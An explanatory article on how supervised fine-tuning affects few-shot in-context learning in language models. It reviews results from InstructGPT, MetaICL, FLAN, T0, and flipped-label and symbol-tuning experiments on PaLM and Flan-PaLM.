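# How supervised fine-tuning changes few-shot learning in language models, and why the changes are hard to inspect

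## Few-shot prompts and supervised fine-tuning

A language model is a neural network that takes text as input and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. Most developers then train the model further to answer questions and follow instructions, and all of this later training is called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the simplest form of post-training, people collect prompts, pair each one with a response they want, and adjust the model's weights to make that response more probable.

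Few-shot learning, or in-context learning, does not change the model's weights. A user puts a few worked examples of a task into the prompt, and the model completes a new case in the same way. Researchers first studied this ability in base models, but most people now use models that have been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and usually other training as well. Fine-tuning changes how a model responds to examples, which improves some uses of few-shot prompts and worsens others. Researchers who look inside the model for the cause have had trouble interpreting what they find.

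### What the model computes

Pretraining rests on next-token prediction. For a text with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the training procedure adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

which is small when the model gives high probability to each token that in fact came next. Nothing in this formula mentions tasks or examples. But a task can be written out as text, as in this prompt:

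```
Review: The plot drags and most of the jokes fall flat.
Sentiment: negative

Review: A warm, funny film with a superb lead.
Sentiment: positive

Review: I walked out after forty minutes.
Sentiment: negative

Review: I would happily watch it again tomorrow.
Sentiment:
```

The text stops after the last colon. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, as it would for any other text, without a separate routine for classifying reviews. An experimenter can take whichever of "positive" and "negative" has the higher probability as the answer, or let the model generate a word and check it. The examples affect the model's output through its activations, the vectors of numbers it computes at each layer for each token. The activations at the final colon depend on everything earlier in the prompt, including the three labels. The model's weights do not change, so the examples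 do not help with a new prompt that omits them.

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, made few-shot prompting widely known. They trained eight models, the largest of which was GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, and tested them without fine-tuning. Zero-shot prompts contained only an instruction or a question, while few-shot prompts also included as many solved examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, where GPT-3 had to answer trivia questions from what it had learned in pretraining, accuracy rose from 64.3% zero-shot to 71.2% few-shot. On WebQuestions, another question-answering dataset, it rose from 14.4% to 41.5%. They suggested that examples helped more on WebQuestions because its questions, or the style of their answers, were unlike most of GPT-3's training text.

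These scores are now of historical interest, but they show that base models were few-shot learners before anyone fine-tuned them to follow instructions. The question is therefore how fine-tuning affects an ability the models already have.

Examples did not always help GPT-3. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage, it scored 76.2% with no examples, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with many. Brown and colleagues point out that the passage alone does not indicate that the answer must be exactly one word, so a language model also assigns probability to other sensible continuations. Several examples ending in a blank make the format clear, but they suggest that one may be too few to establish the pattern. The same format lowered the accuracy of their smallest model by almost 20%.

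### The loss in supervised fine-tuning

Base models are awkward to use without examples in the prompt. When asked for the capital of France, a base model might continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because lists of questions are common in its training text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) uses this case to show the purpose of SFT, after which the model answers "The capital of France is Paris."

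The training objective hardly differs from that of pretraining. Let $x$ be a prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ the tokens of the response that the developer wants. The loss for that pair is

$$L_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

If the response is the single token "positive" and the model gives it probability 0.6, the loss is about 0.51 (using natural logarithms). If training raises the probability to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.11. SFT makes smaller updates than pretraining does. Lambert reports that the developers of OLMo 2, an openly documented model, used a peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT.

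The sum covers only the response tokens. Developers usually mask the prompt, setting the loss on its tokens to zero, because the model has to answer prompts and has little use for predicting what users type. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that loss on prompt tokens wastes part of the training signal and can lead the model to memorise prompts.

*On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) argues against the usual practice of computing the loss only on response tokens. It claims that a model trained with no signal from prompts may perform poorly on unfamiliar ones, and that full weight on responses encourages the model to overfit common response patterns. It proposes multiplying the log-probabilities of prompt tokens by one weight, $\lambda_p$, and those of response tokens by another, $\lambda_r$. The usual loss sets $\lambda_p = 0$ and $\lambda_r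 = 1$.

Masking changes which labels in a few-shot prompt the model is trained to predict. If the film-review prompt above appeared in pretraining text with its last label filled in, the model would be trained on all four labels, and it could predict the last three better by using the labels before them. In SFT with a masked prompt, only the final label contributes to the loss, though the three examples still affect the update because the probability of the response depends on them. If the fine-tuning prompts contain no examples, as is common, no part of the loss directly rewards the use of examples. Some instruction-tuning collections, which gather many tasks phrased as instructions, do include them.

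### What the examples contribute

The three labelled reviews might help simply by showing that the task is sentiment classification and that the allowed answers are "positive" and "negative". A model could do the rest using what it learned from the many reviews and opinions in its pretraining text. The examples might instead supply the input-label mapping, the rule that connects inputs to labels. With these labels, the model would give the same answer in either case, so a correct completion doesn't show which explanation is right.

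Brown and colleagues did not settle whether GPT-3 learns tasks from the prompt or recognizes tasks it learned in pretraining. They thought that translation must come from pretraining, while tasks such as unscrambling words or using an invented word might be learned from the prompt. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, found a way to separate the two processes, which they call task recognition and task learning. Under pure task recognition, the prediction depends on which inputs and labels appear in the prompt, but not on how they are paired. Under task learning, the prediction depends on the pairing.

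Their experiment changed the labels in 16 classification datasets and kept three conditions:

- correct labels, with which both recognition and learning can help;
- labels drawn at random from the usual set, so that "The movie is great" may carry the label "negative" and only recognition is of use;
- numbers, letters or symbols in place of the words, with an uninformative prompt, so that the model has to get the mapping from the examples.

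Even digits can carry associations from pretraining. The researchers found that "0" tended to be associated with "negative", so they drew a new assignment of symbols to classes for every prompt.

They ran this on three families of models without instruction tuning, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. With random labels, accuracy was above chance throughout but stayed roughly flat as models grew and as examples were added. The smallest GPT-3 model beat the random baseline by about 10 points with only eight examples. With symbols, small models mostly did worse than with random labels, but larger ones improved steeply as examples were added. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with symbols as with correct labels. So even a very small model can recognise a task, but learning a new mapping requires a large model and enough examples.

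It is less clear how far this generalises. The tests cover only classification, and the curve for symbols was flatter on natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) than on sentiment. Pan and colleagues also concede that a large model may be matching the new pattern to some concept from pretraining, which would make their "learning" an advanced kind of recognition. The two would still differ in behaviour, and that is the difference that matters for fine-tuning, because training might strengthen recognition while leaving learning unchanged or even weakening it.

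### Four measurements

It follows that "few-shot ability" is too loose a phrase for what fine-tuning changes. At least four quantities need separate names:

1. Zero-shot accuracy, the score with no examples in the prompt.
2. Few-shot accuracy, the score with examples.
3. The gain from examples, which is few-shot accuracy minus zero-shot accuracy.
4. The rate at which the model follows examples that contradict its semantic prior, that is, the answer it would favour from the meaning of the words alone.

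They can move in different directions within a single fine-tuned model. The clearest early evidence comes from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, a set of models built on GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports scores for GPT-3 and for a version with SFT alone, so the effect of SFT can be separated from that of the later training stages. The table gives scores on three of the tasks for models with 6 billion parameters. In SST, the model identifies the sentiment of snippets from film reviews, and in DROP, it answers questions that require counting or comparing facts in a passage. The gains are calculated by subtracting one score from another.

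| Task and metric | Model | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Gain from examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, accuracy (%) | GPT-3 | 61.6 | 93.0 | 31.4 |
| | SFT | 88.8 | 93.3 | 4.5 |
| DROP, F1 | GPT-3 | 19.96 | 30.08 | 10.12 |
| | SFT | 13.23 | 30.99 | 17.76 |
| French to English, BLEU | GPT-3 | 34.99 | 35.49 | 0.50 |
| | SFT | 33.25 | 31.76 | −1.49 |

On sentiment, the gain from examples nearly vanished because the model now did well from the instruction alone. Accuracy with examples stayed the same to within two or three questions out of 872, so the smaller gain does not mean that SFT damaged few-shot learning. On DROP, zero-shot performance fell by a third while few-shot performance barely moved, so the gain from examples grew. One plausible cause is the form of the answers. F1 here measures overlap with a short target answer, and a model trained on people's full replies may write too much unless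 the prompt includes examples of short answers. The published scores do not test this explanation. In translation, both scores fell, and examples went from helping slightly to hurting slightly.

The effect of SFT also depends on model size. The largest GPT-3 already scored 89.8% on SST without examples, which left SFT little to improve. Two features of the training also limit what these numbers can show. Some of the prompts that OpenAI's contractors wrote for the first version were few-shot prompts, so the models were not fine-tuned only on questions without examples. The team also chose its final SFT models by their scores from a reward model trained on human preferences, so preference data had some influence on the SFT results.

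None of the figures in the table measures the fourth quantity. To measure it, the examples have to conflict with the semantic prior, for instance by swapping "positive" and "negative" in all three film reviews. A model that follows the examples will then label the fourth review, which is favourable, "negative". A model with high few-shot accuracy on correct labels may not do this, because task recognition alone can produce a high score.

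### Why instruct models are hard to interpret

Most instruct models, the released versions trained to follow instructions, have had more than SFT. In the common order Lambert describes, SFT comes first and teaches the question-and-answer format. Preference training comes next. People or other models compare pairs of responses, and the developer trains the model towards the kind they prefer, often by reinforcement learning against a reward model fitted to the comparisons. The last stage is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe, used about a million examples for SFT, a million preference pairs and 10,000 prompts for the last stage.

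Developers sometimes depart from this order. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with a small SFT stage, then large-scale reinforcement learning, then SFT on roughly 800,000 samples, and then more reinforcement learning. In several recipes from 2026, developers train separate specialist models and use them as teachers for a single final model.

A comparison between a base model and its instruct version therefore measures the combined effect of all these stages, which can be misleading. In the InstructGPT results at 175 billion parameters, few-shot F1 on DROP was 35.27 for GPT-3, 35.85 after SFT, and 27.78 after reinforcement learning as well. Someone who saw only the first and last scores could easily blame the loss of seven and a half points on the SFT demonstrations, even though the score held steady after SFT. When the researchers mixed pretraining text into the reinforcement learning,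 the score recovered to 33.34. These scores don't perfectly isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the models that went on to it started from a different SFT run, which was shorter and included some pretraining data.

Base and instruct models are often tested differently. According to Lambert, evaluators more often compare the probabilities of the possible answers when testing base models, while the standard for post-trained models is to generate an answer and check it for an exact match. An instruct model also normally receives its prompt inside a chat template, a fixed layout that marks who is speaking. If the format of a test doesn't match the format a model produces, the model's score can drop sharply. Any of these factors may contribute to a difference between base and instruct scores.

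A paper's "base model" may already have been fine-tuned, so that label needs checking as well. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) compares a model's activations before and after SFT on single tasks such as arithmetic and refusing harmful requests. Its "base model" is Gemma 3 1B IT, which Google had already tuned to follow instructions.

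## Fine-tuning on prompts that contain examples

When developers mask the prompt, SFT rewards the use of examples only if the training prompts contain some. In 2021 two groups of researchers put solved examples in their training prompts for this reason, while others trained models mainly on written instructions. Later models score higher, but these experiments are still useful because the researchers started from models with no post-training and used only supervised fine-tuning, so preference data and reinforcement learning cannot explain the changes.

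### MetaICL

Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *MetaICL*, fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, a model with 770 million parameters, directly on in-context learning. They drew on 142 English datasets, covering classification, question answering, natural language inference (NLI) and paraphrase detection. Each training step went like this:

1. Pick one of the training tasks at random.
2. Draw $k+1$ labelled examples from that task.
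3. Join the first $k$ inputs and their labels into one text, and add the last input without its label.
4. Adjust the weights to make the missing label more probable.

The loss for one such text is

$$-\log p_\theta(y_{k+1} \mid x_1, y_1, \dots, x_k, y_k, x_{k+1}).$$

This is the SFT loss with a masked prompt, where the prompt consists of examples. The film-review prompt from the previous section would be a training item with $k=3$, and the next item might come from a medical question-answering dataset. No instruction names the task, so the model can lower its loss by working out the task from the examples. It can also lower its loss somewhat by guessing the task from what the last input looks like.

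At test time, the prompt had the same layout, with 16 examples from a task outside the training set. The researchers took the allowed answer with the highest probability as the prediction.

They also trained a reversed version, called the channel model, in which each label comes before its input and the model learns to predict the last input from its label. To classify a review, the researchers compute the probability of the review's text after "positive" and after "negative", then choose the label that makes the text more probable. By Bayes' rule, $P(y \mid x) \propto P(x \mid y)P(y)$, so this picks the most probable label if all labels are equally likely beforehand.

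Min and colleagues split the datasets between training and testing in seven ways. The first split used 61 datasets with at least 10,000 examples each for training and 26 smaller ones for testing. Four of the other splits each kept one kind of task out of training. The table gives average scores (accuracy, or for classification an F1 score that counts every class equally). "Base" is GPT-2 Large before fine-tuning.

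| Training tasks → test tasks | Base, 16 examples | Trained and tested without examples | MetaICL, 16 examples | Base channel, 16 examples | Channel MetaICL, 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large datasets → small datasets | 38.2 | 35.6 | 43.3 | 43.1 | 49.1 |
| Classification → classification | 37.4 | 37.3 | 43.4 | 46.3 | 50.7 |
| Other tasks → classification | 37.4 | 36.8 | 38.1 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
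| Question answering → question answering | 40.1 | 45.7 | 46.0 | 40.8 | 44.9 |
| Other tasks → question answering | 40.1 | 36.0 | 38.5 | 40.8 | 41.9 |
| Other tasks → NLI | 34.0 | 40.7 | 49.0 | 39.9 | 54.6 |
| Other tasks → paraphrase detection | 33.7 | 30.6 | 33.1 | 45.4 | 52.2 |

In the first split, training raised the 16-example score by about five points. It also made the choice of examples matter less. With the worst of five sets of examples, the score rose from 35.3 to 41.7. But the base model gained nearly as much without training when the researchers reversed the prompt.

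The paper describes its method as consistently better than the baselines. The table supports this for the channel version, which beats the base channel model in every row. The evidence is weaker for the ordinary version, which scores slightly below the base model in two rows and barely above it in a third.

Min and colleagues also tested prompts with human-written instructions, using a smaller set of 32 training tasks and 12 test tasks. Adding instructions raised the score of the ordinary MetaICL model from 40.4 to 43.2, and that of the base model with examples from 34.5 to 45.2. On these tasks, adding instructions to the prompt helped the base model more than training on examples did. Channel MetaICL with instructions scored highest, at 46.9.

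### In-context tuning

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2021) independently developed almost the same training in *Meta-learning via Language Model In-context Tuning*, with an instruction placed before the examples. They tested models of under a billion parameters on two collections of tasks. BinaryClfs has 204 yes-or-no classification tasks, and they kept tasks similar to the test tasks out of training. LAMA has 29 tasks that ask for facts, each about one relation, such as the link between a person and a birthplace. They trained on some relations and tested on others.

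In early runs, models did well on LAMA partly by repeating answers from the examples in the prompt. The researchers therefore pruned the data until no answer made up more than 2.5% of the answers in a task. Otherwise, training could have seemed to improve few-shot learning when it had only taught the model to copy.

BinaryClfs results are given in AUC-ROC, the chance that a model ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing scores 50. GPT-2 Large scored 51.0 from the instruction alone and 58.3 with five examples. After fine-tuning with instructions only, it scored 66.3 without examples. After fine-tuning with instructions and five examples, it scored 69.8 with five examples. Most of the improvement did not depend on examples in the training prompts. The advantage of examples shrank from 7.3 points to 3.5, though the second figure compares two separately trained models.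 On LAMA, fine-tuning raised the largest model's score from 11.2% to 21.9% without examples and from 23.7% to 28.8% with five.

The gain in stability is easier to attribute to the examples. Base models often favour labels that appear near the end of the prompt, so reordering the examples can change the answer. Chen and colleagues found that in-context tuning reduced the variance in accuracy due to example order by 68% on LAMA and 83% on BinaryClfs. It reduced the variance due to the choice of examples by 56% and 40%, respectively. They suspect this is because training included many different selections and orders of examples.

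They also compared two ways of using five examples from a new task: putting them in the in-context-tuned model's prompt, and fine-tuning the instruction-tuned model further on them. GPT-2 Large scored 69.8 with the first method and 69.4 with the second.

Min et al. and Chen et al. show that fine-tuning on few-shot prompts can improve few-shot performance. Their main comparisons don't show how fine-tuning on prompts without examples affects few-shot performance, which matters a great deal for modern instruct models. After fine-tuning a model on prompts without examples, they either tested it without examples or fine-tuned it again. They did not test it with examples in the prompt and compare the result with the base model's few-shot score.

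### FLAN and training on instructions

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) instead wanted a model to carry out a new task from a written description, with no examples. They started from LaMDA-PT, a Google base model with 137 billion parameters, and collected 62 datasets. For each dataset, they wrote ten templates that turned its items into instructions. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, for instance by asking for a film review rather than its sentiment. In classification tasks, the prompt ended with a list of the allowed answers. They called the fine-tuned model FLAN.

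To test FLAN on unseen tasks, "Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners" sorted the datasets into 12 clusters by type of task. It then trained a separate model for each test cluster, leaving out every dataset in that cluster. With the best template for each dataset, zero-shot FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets.

A further FLAN experiment included as many as 16 examples in each prompt, both in training and at test time. FLAN's few-shot scores therefore come from a model trained on few-shot prompts, and they don't show how a model trained on instructions alone would use examples. The table compares FLAN's average scores across its templates with the base model's. In WebNLG, the model turns structured data into sentences. ANLI R1 is a deliberately difficult NLI dataset.

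| Task and metric | Base, zero-shot | Base, few-shot | FLAN, zero-shot | FLAN, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 sentiment, accuracy (%) | 51.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 | 94.4 |
| TriviaQA, exact match (%) | 18.4 | 55.1 | 55.0 | 57.2 |
| French to English, BLEU | 7.2 | 34.7 | 35.5 | 38.0 |
| English to Romanian, BLEU | 3.5 | 22.9 | 16.7 | 20.5 |
| WebNLG, ROUGE-1 | 13.9 | 68.3 | 50.6 | 68.5 |
| ANLI R1, accuracy (%) | 39.6 | 39.0 | 47.7 | 44.2 |

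On the first three tasks, FLAN did about as well with no examples as the base model did with five or ten. The base model could evidently already translate French and answer trivia questions, but it needed examples in the prompt to do so. After fine-tuning, the instruction was enough. Fine-tuning changed few-shot scores much less, and on translation into Romanian FLAN scored below the base model even with examples. WebNLG was the only task where examples still improved FLAN's score by much, and Wei and colleagues suggest that examples help most when the form of the output is complicated.

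The comparison isn't exact. The base model received prompts that OpenAI had written for GPT-3, because it performed poorly with FLAN's instructions, and it usually received fewer examples than FLAN. Examples lowered FLAN's score on all three rounds of ANLI, including R1, although they raised its average score in every task cluster tested.

Wei and colleagues also tested whether instructions mattered, since training on many tasks might help without them. They fine-tuned one model on inputs and outputs alone. It averaged 37.3 on four held-out types of task when tested with instructions, against FLAN's 55.2. Part of that gap may come from the change in format, since the model was given instructions only at test time. But a model given the task and dataset names in both training and testing, so that the format matched, still averaged only 47.0.

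### Size and the wording of prompts

FLAN's training improved performance on held-out tasks in models with 68 and 137 billion parameters but reduced it in models with 8 billion or fewer. Wei and colleagues proposed that learning the training tasks used up the smaller models' capacity.

A second project casts doubt on that explanation. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned T0, a model with 11 billion parameters, on prompts with no examples. T0 beat its base model on every held-out dataset and matched or beat zero-shot GPT-3, which is about 16 times its size, on 9 of 11 datasets. A version with 3 billion parameters also improved. The researchers suggest that their results differed from FLAN's because T0 came from T5, which learned to fill in missing text before it learned to continue text, and because their prompts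 were more varied. Volunteers wrote the prompts in response to an open call, and in one of them a Quora administrator asks the model whether to merge two questions.

In their experiments, going from one prompt per dataset to an average of 5.7 raised the median score on 8 of the 11 held-out datasets. Wei and colleagues, however, had found almost no benefit from extra templates.

T0's accuracy could also depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the best ending for a passage, its median accuracy was 33.65%. Removing the instructions and leaving only the passage raised it to 57.93%. The task is already to continue text, so an instruction adds little and can get in the way. FLAN had the same weakness. It beat its base model on only three of seven commonsense and pronoun tasks, many of which were in the form of unfinished sentences.

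### Collections that combine instructions and examples

*Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) covers many more tasks. Its 88 contributors assembled 1,616 of them, each with a written definition, correct examples and incorrect examples. The researchers trained an 11-billion-parameter T5 model on 757 English tasks from the collection and called the result Tk-Instruct. Its usual prompt contained a definition and two correct examples, the combination that worked best.

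On 119 unseen English tasks, Tk-Instruct beat the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT by 9.9 points of ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer. InstructGPT had also been trained with reinforcement learning, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of supervised fine-tuning. Tk-Instruct also had the advantage of training on answers in the benchmark's style, and matching that style raises overlap scores. In a human evaluation by Wang and colleagues, judges rated Tk-Instruct's answers at least as good as the reference in 77% of cases.

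*The Flan Collection* (2023) then merged the main public collections, added new templates and trained models with a mixture of prompt settings. These models did better than those trained on the earlier FLAN data or on Super-NaturalInstructions, including on MMLU and BBH, two broad benchmarks held out from training. The collections also differ in their tasks and templates, so these comparisons do not show how much the mixture of prompt settings contributed.

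### What counts as an unseen task

All these results assume that the test tasks were new to the model, but a held-out dataset may resemble the training data in subject, required skill, or layout. A model trained for thousands of steps to choose from a list of allowed answers has learned something useful for any test that ends with such a list, even if the question is of a new kind. FLAN's classification prompts included this list in both training and testing.

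The researchers took several precautions:

- Wang and colleagues removed any training task that came from the same source dataset as a test task. They also scored two trivial strategies, copying the answer from an example and copying the input, to see how many points a model could collect without doing the task.
- Wei and colleagues removed whole clusters, and when they tested NLI they removed paraphrase detection as well, because both tasks compare the meaning of two sentences.
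- Sanh and colleagues held out NLI, pronoun resolution, word-sense disambiguation and sentence completion. They included the last of these because they thought it might be too close to NLI to leave in training.

Sanh and colleagues concede that the boundaries between categories of language tasks are fuzzy, and they grouped datasets mostly by format because skills are hard to separate. Commonsense datasets, for example, range from grade-school science to American customs.

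MetaICL gives the best direct evidence on format, because it tested the same kinds of task with and without related training. Ordinary MetaICL scored 46.0 on question answering when the training set included other question-answering datasets, and 38.5, below the base model, when it did not. Classification scores fell similarly, from 43.4 to 38.1. A good part of the apparent skill at learning from examples therefore depended on training on similar kinds of task. The channel version lost almost nothing on classification, perhaps because it predicts ordinary text rather than labels, but it lost three points on question answering.

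Training on related tasks can make the examples unnecessary. When the training and test tasks were both question answering, the model trained and tested without examples came within 0.3 points of MetaICL. Min and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of the tasks. The gain on natural language inference (NLI) is harder to explain by similarity. MetaICL was trained on no NLI tasks but scored 49.0 on them, compared with 34.0 for the base model.

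Another MetaICL experiment varied the training tasks while keeping their number at 13. With a broad set, including question answering, NLI and relation extraction, MetaICL scored 45.6 on the small datasets. With only sentiment, topic and hate-speech classification, it scored 38.8, hardly better than the base model's 38.2. Training on the narrow set improved performance on the test tasks very little, even though every training prompt contained examples.

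The pretraining text may also have contained test items. Wei and colleagues looked for test items that shared a run of roughly 13 words with that text, and rescored FLAN without them. FLAN did not generally score worse on the remaining items. In datasets such as DROP, nearly every item overlapped, but almost always in the passage rather than the answer. This check addresses memorised answers, but it cannot rule out that fine-tuning on similar tasks raised the scores.

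The examples in these prompts had correct labels, so the scores don't distinguish task recognition from task learning, whichever tasks are held out. Researchers later tested for task learning by flipping the labels in prompts for Flan-PaLM, an instruction-tuned version of Google's PaLM.

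## Flipped and arbitrary labels in PaLM and Flan-PaLM

In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues tested several families of models, including PaLM and Flan-PaLM, on few-shot prompts with flipped labels. In a second test, they replaced the labels with arbitrary words. Some of the prompts used to fine-tune Flan-PaLM also contained examples.

### One prompt with three sets of labels

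The film reviews from earlier can serve as the prompt. The researchers put each text after "Input:" and its label after "Output:", with no instruction. The last row shows the answer consistent with the examples' labels.

| Input | Normal labels | Flipped labels | Arbitrary labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plot drags and most of the jokes fall flat. | negative | positive | foo |
| A warm, funny film with a superb lead. | positive | negative | bar |
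| I would happily watch it again tomorrow. | *positive* | *negative* | *bar* |

With flipped labels, the examples contradict the model's semantic prior. When the labels are "foo" and "bar", or the symbols that Pan and colleagues used, the model has to work out what each label stands for from the examples, or guess.

Jerry Wei and colleagues flipped the labels in the examples but marked the answers against the true labels. A model that follows flipped examples therefore gets a low score. Suppose a model is right on a share $a$ of items when it goes by the usual meaning of the labels, and applies the flipped rule on a share $f$ of them. Its accuracy is then roughly

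$$(1-f)\,a + f\,(1-a).$$

For $a = 0.9$, this gives 90% if the model never applies the flipped rule, 50% if it applies it half the time, and 10% if it always does. Guessing also gives 50%, so a model that scores well below 50% must be systematically wrong, and the flipped examples are the obvious cause.

For the inference to hold, the model must do better than chance when it goes by the usual meaning. Otherwise, a low score could just mean that it is bad at the task. The model must also answer with one of the two labels. Small models sometimes gave other answers, which counted as wrong and lowered accuracy without any flipping.

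### What fine-tuning changed

The main experiments used 16 examples per class (32 in a two-class prompt) and 100 test items from each dataset. Each test item came with a different set of examples. The seven datasets covered sentiment, hate speech, duplicate questions and similar classification tasks. For PaLM and Flan-PaLM, the paper gives averages over six datasets. The flipped-label average seems to cover only five, because the researchers left out one dataset with six classes and another whose prompts were too long for PaLM.

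Flan-PaLM did better than PaLM on arbitrary labels. The difference was largest for the smallest models. Flan-PaLM-8B, with 8 billion parameters, beat PaLM-8B by 9.6 percentage points and nearly matched PaLM-62B. Flan-PaLM followed flipped labels less than PaLM did, staying closer to the true labels at every size and on every dataset tested. When every example had the wrong label, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, while no Flan-PaLM model fell clearly below chance.

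So fine-tuning made the models better at learning a new mapping but worse at following one that contradicted the usual meaning of the labels. Both changes could occur if fine-tuning strengthened both the use of the examples and the semantic prior, but strengthened the prior more. Let $m$ be how strongly the examples favour the answer they demonstrate, and $s$ how strongly the meaning of the labels favours the usual answer. With arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", only $m$ matters. With flipped labels, the model follows the examples if $m > s$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fine-tuning raises $m$ from 3 to 4 and $s$ from 2 to 6. The model then does better on arbitrary labels but stops following flipped ones. It also improves on normal labels, where $m$ and $s$ add up, and an ordinary few-shot benchmark would show only that improvement.

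We can't tell from the experiment whether $s$ increases because instruction tuning gives a model more prior knowledge about labels or because it makes the model rely more on the knowledge it already had. Jerry Wei and colleagues leave this question open.

Flan-PaLM still mostly gave the usual answers when the same group later repeated the flipped-label test on six datasets that were not in its training data. This is evidence against a simpler explanation, that Flan-PaLM had already trained on some of the original test datasets. The sentiment dataset SST-2, for instance, was among the 62 used for FLAN, and a model fine-tuned on those reviews with their ordinary labels might well keep giving those labels.

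### Random labels and model size

A year earlier, in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) had found that the labels in the examples hardly need to be correct. They tested six models, from 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on up to 26 datasets, using prompts with 16 examples. Replacing the correct labels with ones drawn at random from the allowed set lowered accuracy by 0 to 5 points. Replacing the input texts with unrelated sentences, or the labels with random English words, often lowered it far more. They concluded that examples help mainly by showing what the inputs look like, which answers are allowed and how inputs and answers are laid out.

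PaLM's fall to 31% shows that this does not hold for all models. Jerry Wei and colleagues explain the difference by model size. The largest model that Min, Lyu and colleagues tested was the base version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters. GPT-3 did not follow flipped labels in the 2023 tests either, even with twice as many examples, and its accuracy dropped to about chance but not well below. Larger or newer models did follow the flipped labels. Accuracy for text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's InstructGPT models, fell from 90.3% with normal labels to 22.5% with flipped ones. By the formula above, it applied the flipped rule on about 84% of the items.

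Size explains a good deal within the PaLM family, whose models shared their training data, but it is harder to use as an explanation across families. OpenAI had not published the sizes of its InstructGPT and Codex models, so the researchers had to assume their order by size. They also had to class a GPT-3 model with 175 billion parameters as "small" because it behaved like a small model. The text-davinci-002 result also shows that a model can follow flipped labels even after post-training. The researchers did not know which base model text-davinci-002 came from, so they could not measure how post-training had changed it.

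Some datasets were also exceptions. On SUBJ, which asks whether a sentence is subjective or objective, examples with flipped labels lowered the accuracy of every model, including the small ones. Min, Lyu and colleagues also found larger losses in some cases, up to nearly 14 points for one model on financial news.

Labels also affect small models. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) again found that random labels do little harm, this time in base models of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters. But when all eight examples were labelled "cat", accuracy on descriptions of dogs fell to 12% or less. A similar effect appeared when the labels varied, so that a model could not reasonably infer that the answer was always the same. With a mixture of five nonsense words as labels, the models gave those words 42–67% of the probability and "dog" less than 0.2%. These models evidently took the set of possible answers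 from the prompt, whether or not they learned which answer went with which input.

Fine-tuning can strengthen this tendency. Min, Lyu and colleagues tested MetaICL, the model trained entirely on few-shot prompts, and found that random labels lowered its score by only 0.1 to 0.9 points. Even when every label was wrong, MetaICL kept 92% of the improvement it got from examples on classification tasks and all of the improvement on multiple-choice questions. They suggest that a model learns in training to use whatever is easiest to exploit, and that the format of a prompt is easier to exploit than the pairing of inputs with labels. The training data for both MetaICL and Flan-PaLM included prompts with examples, but these had ordinary labels that the model could often have guessed.

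### Symbol tuning

Two months after the PaLM comparison, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, removed this shortcut from the training data. They took 22 classification datasets, left out the instructions, and replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols. The loss is that of MetaICL with the labels disguised:

$$-\log p_\theta\big(\sigma(y_{k+1}) \mid x_1, \sigma(y_1), \dots, x_k, \sigma(y_k), x_{k+1}\big),$$

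where $\sigma$ assigns a randomly chosen symbol to each class. The model cannot predict $\sigma(y_{k+1})$ from the last input alone, since nothing about a film review indicates that its label should be, say, "orange". It has to look at the other reviews and their labels.

The researchers used about 30,000 symbols (numbers, strings of letters and unrelated words) and put 2 to 10 examples of each class in a prompt. They started from Flan-PaLM, not PaLM, and trained for 4,000 steps, or 1,000 for the largest model. Most of the change came within the first 2,000 steps. As a control, they gave other copies of Flan-PaLM the same number of extra steps of ordinary instruction tuning.

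They then tested on eleven datasets that neither round of fine-tuning had used, with four examples per class and symbols that were new to the model. In the flipped-label test, they also flipped the answer key. This reverses the earlier paper's scale, so a score above 50% means that the model followed the examples. In the table, "more IT" is the control, "62B-c" is a 62-billion-parameter model with longer pretraining, and the arbitrary-label prompts contain no instructions. Random guessing would score 42.4% on arbitrary labels.

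| Flan-PaLM model | Arbitrary labels: before | more IT | symbol tuning | Flipped labels: before | more IT | symbol tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 44.2 | 45.6 | 52.8 | 26.5 | 26.3 | 53.0 |
| 62B | 50.5 | 54.3 | 60.3 | 23.8 | 24.2 | 57.5 |
| 62B-c | 51.0 | 52.4 | 62.1 | 27.3 | 26.5 | 62.3 |
| 540B | 58.1 | 59.5 | 63.6 | 20.7 | 19.2 | 54.7 |

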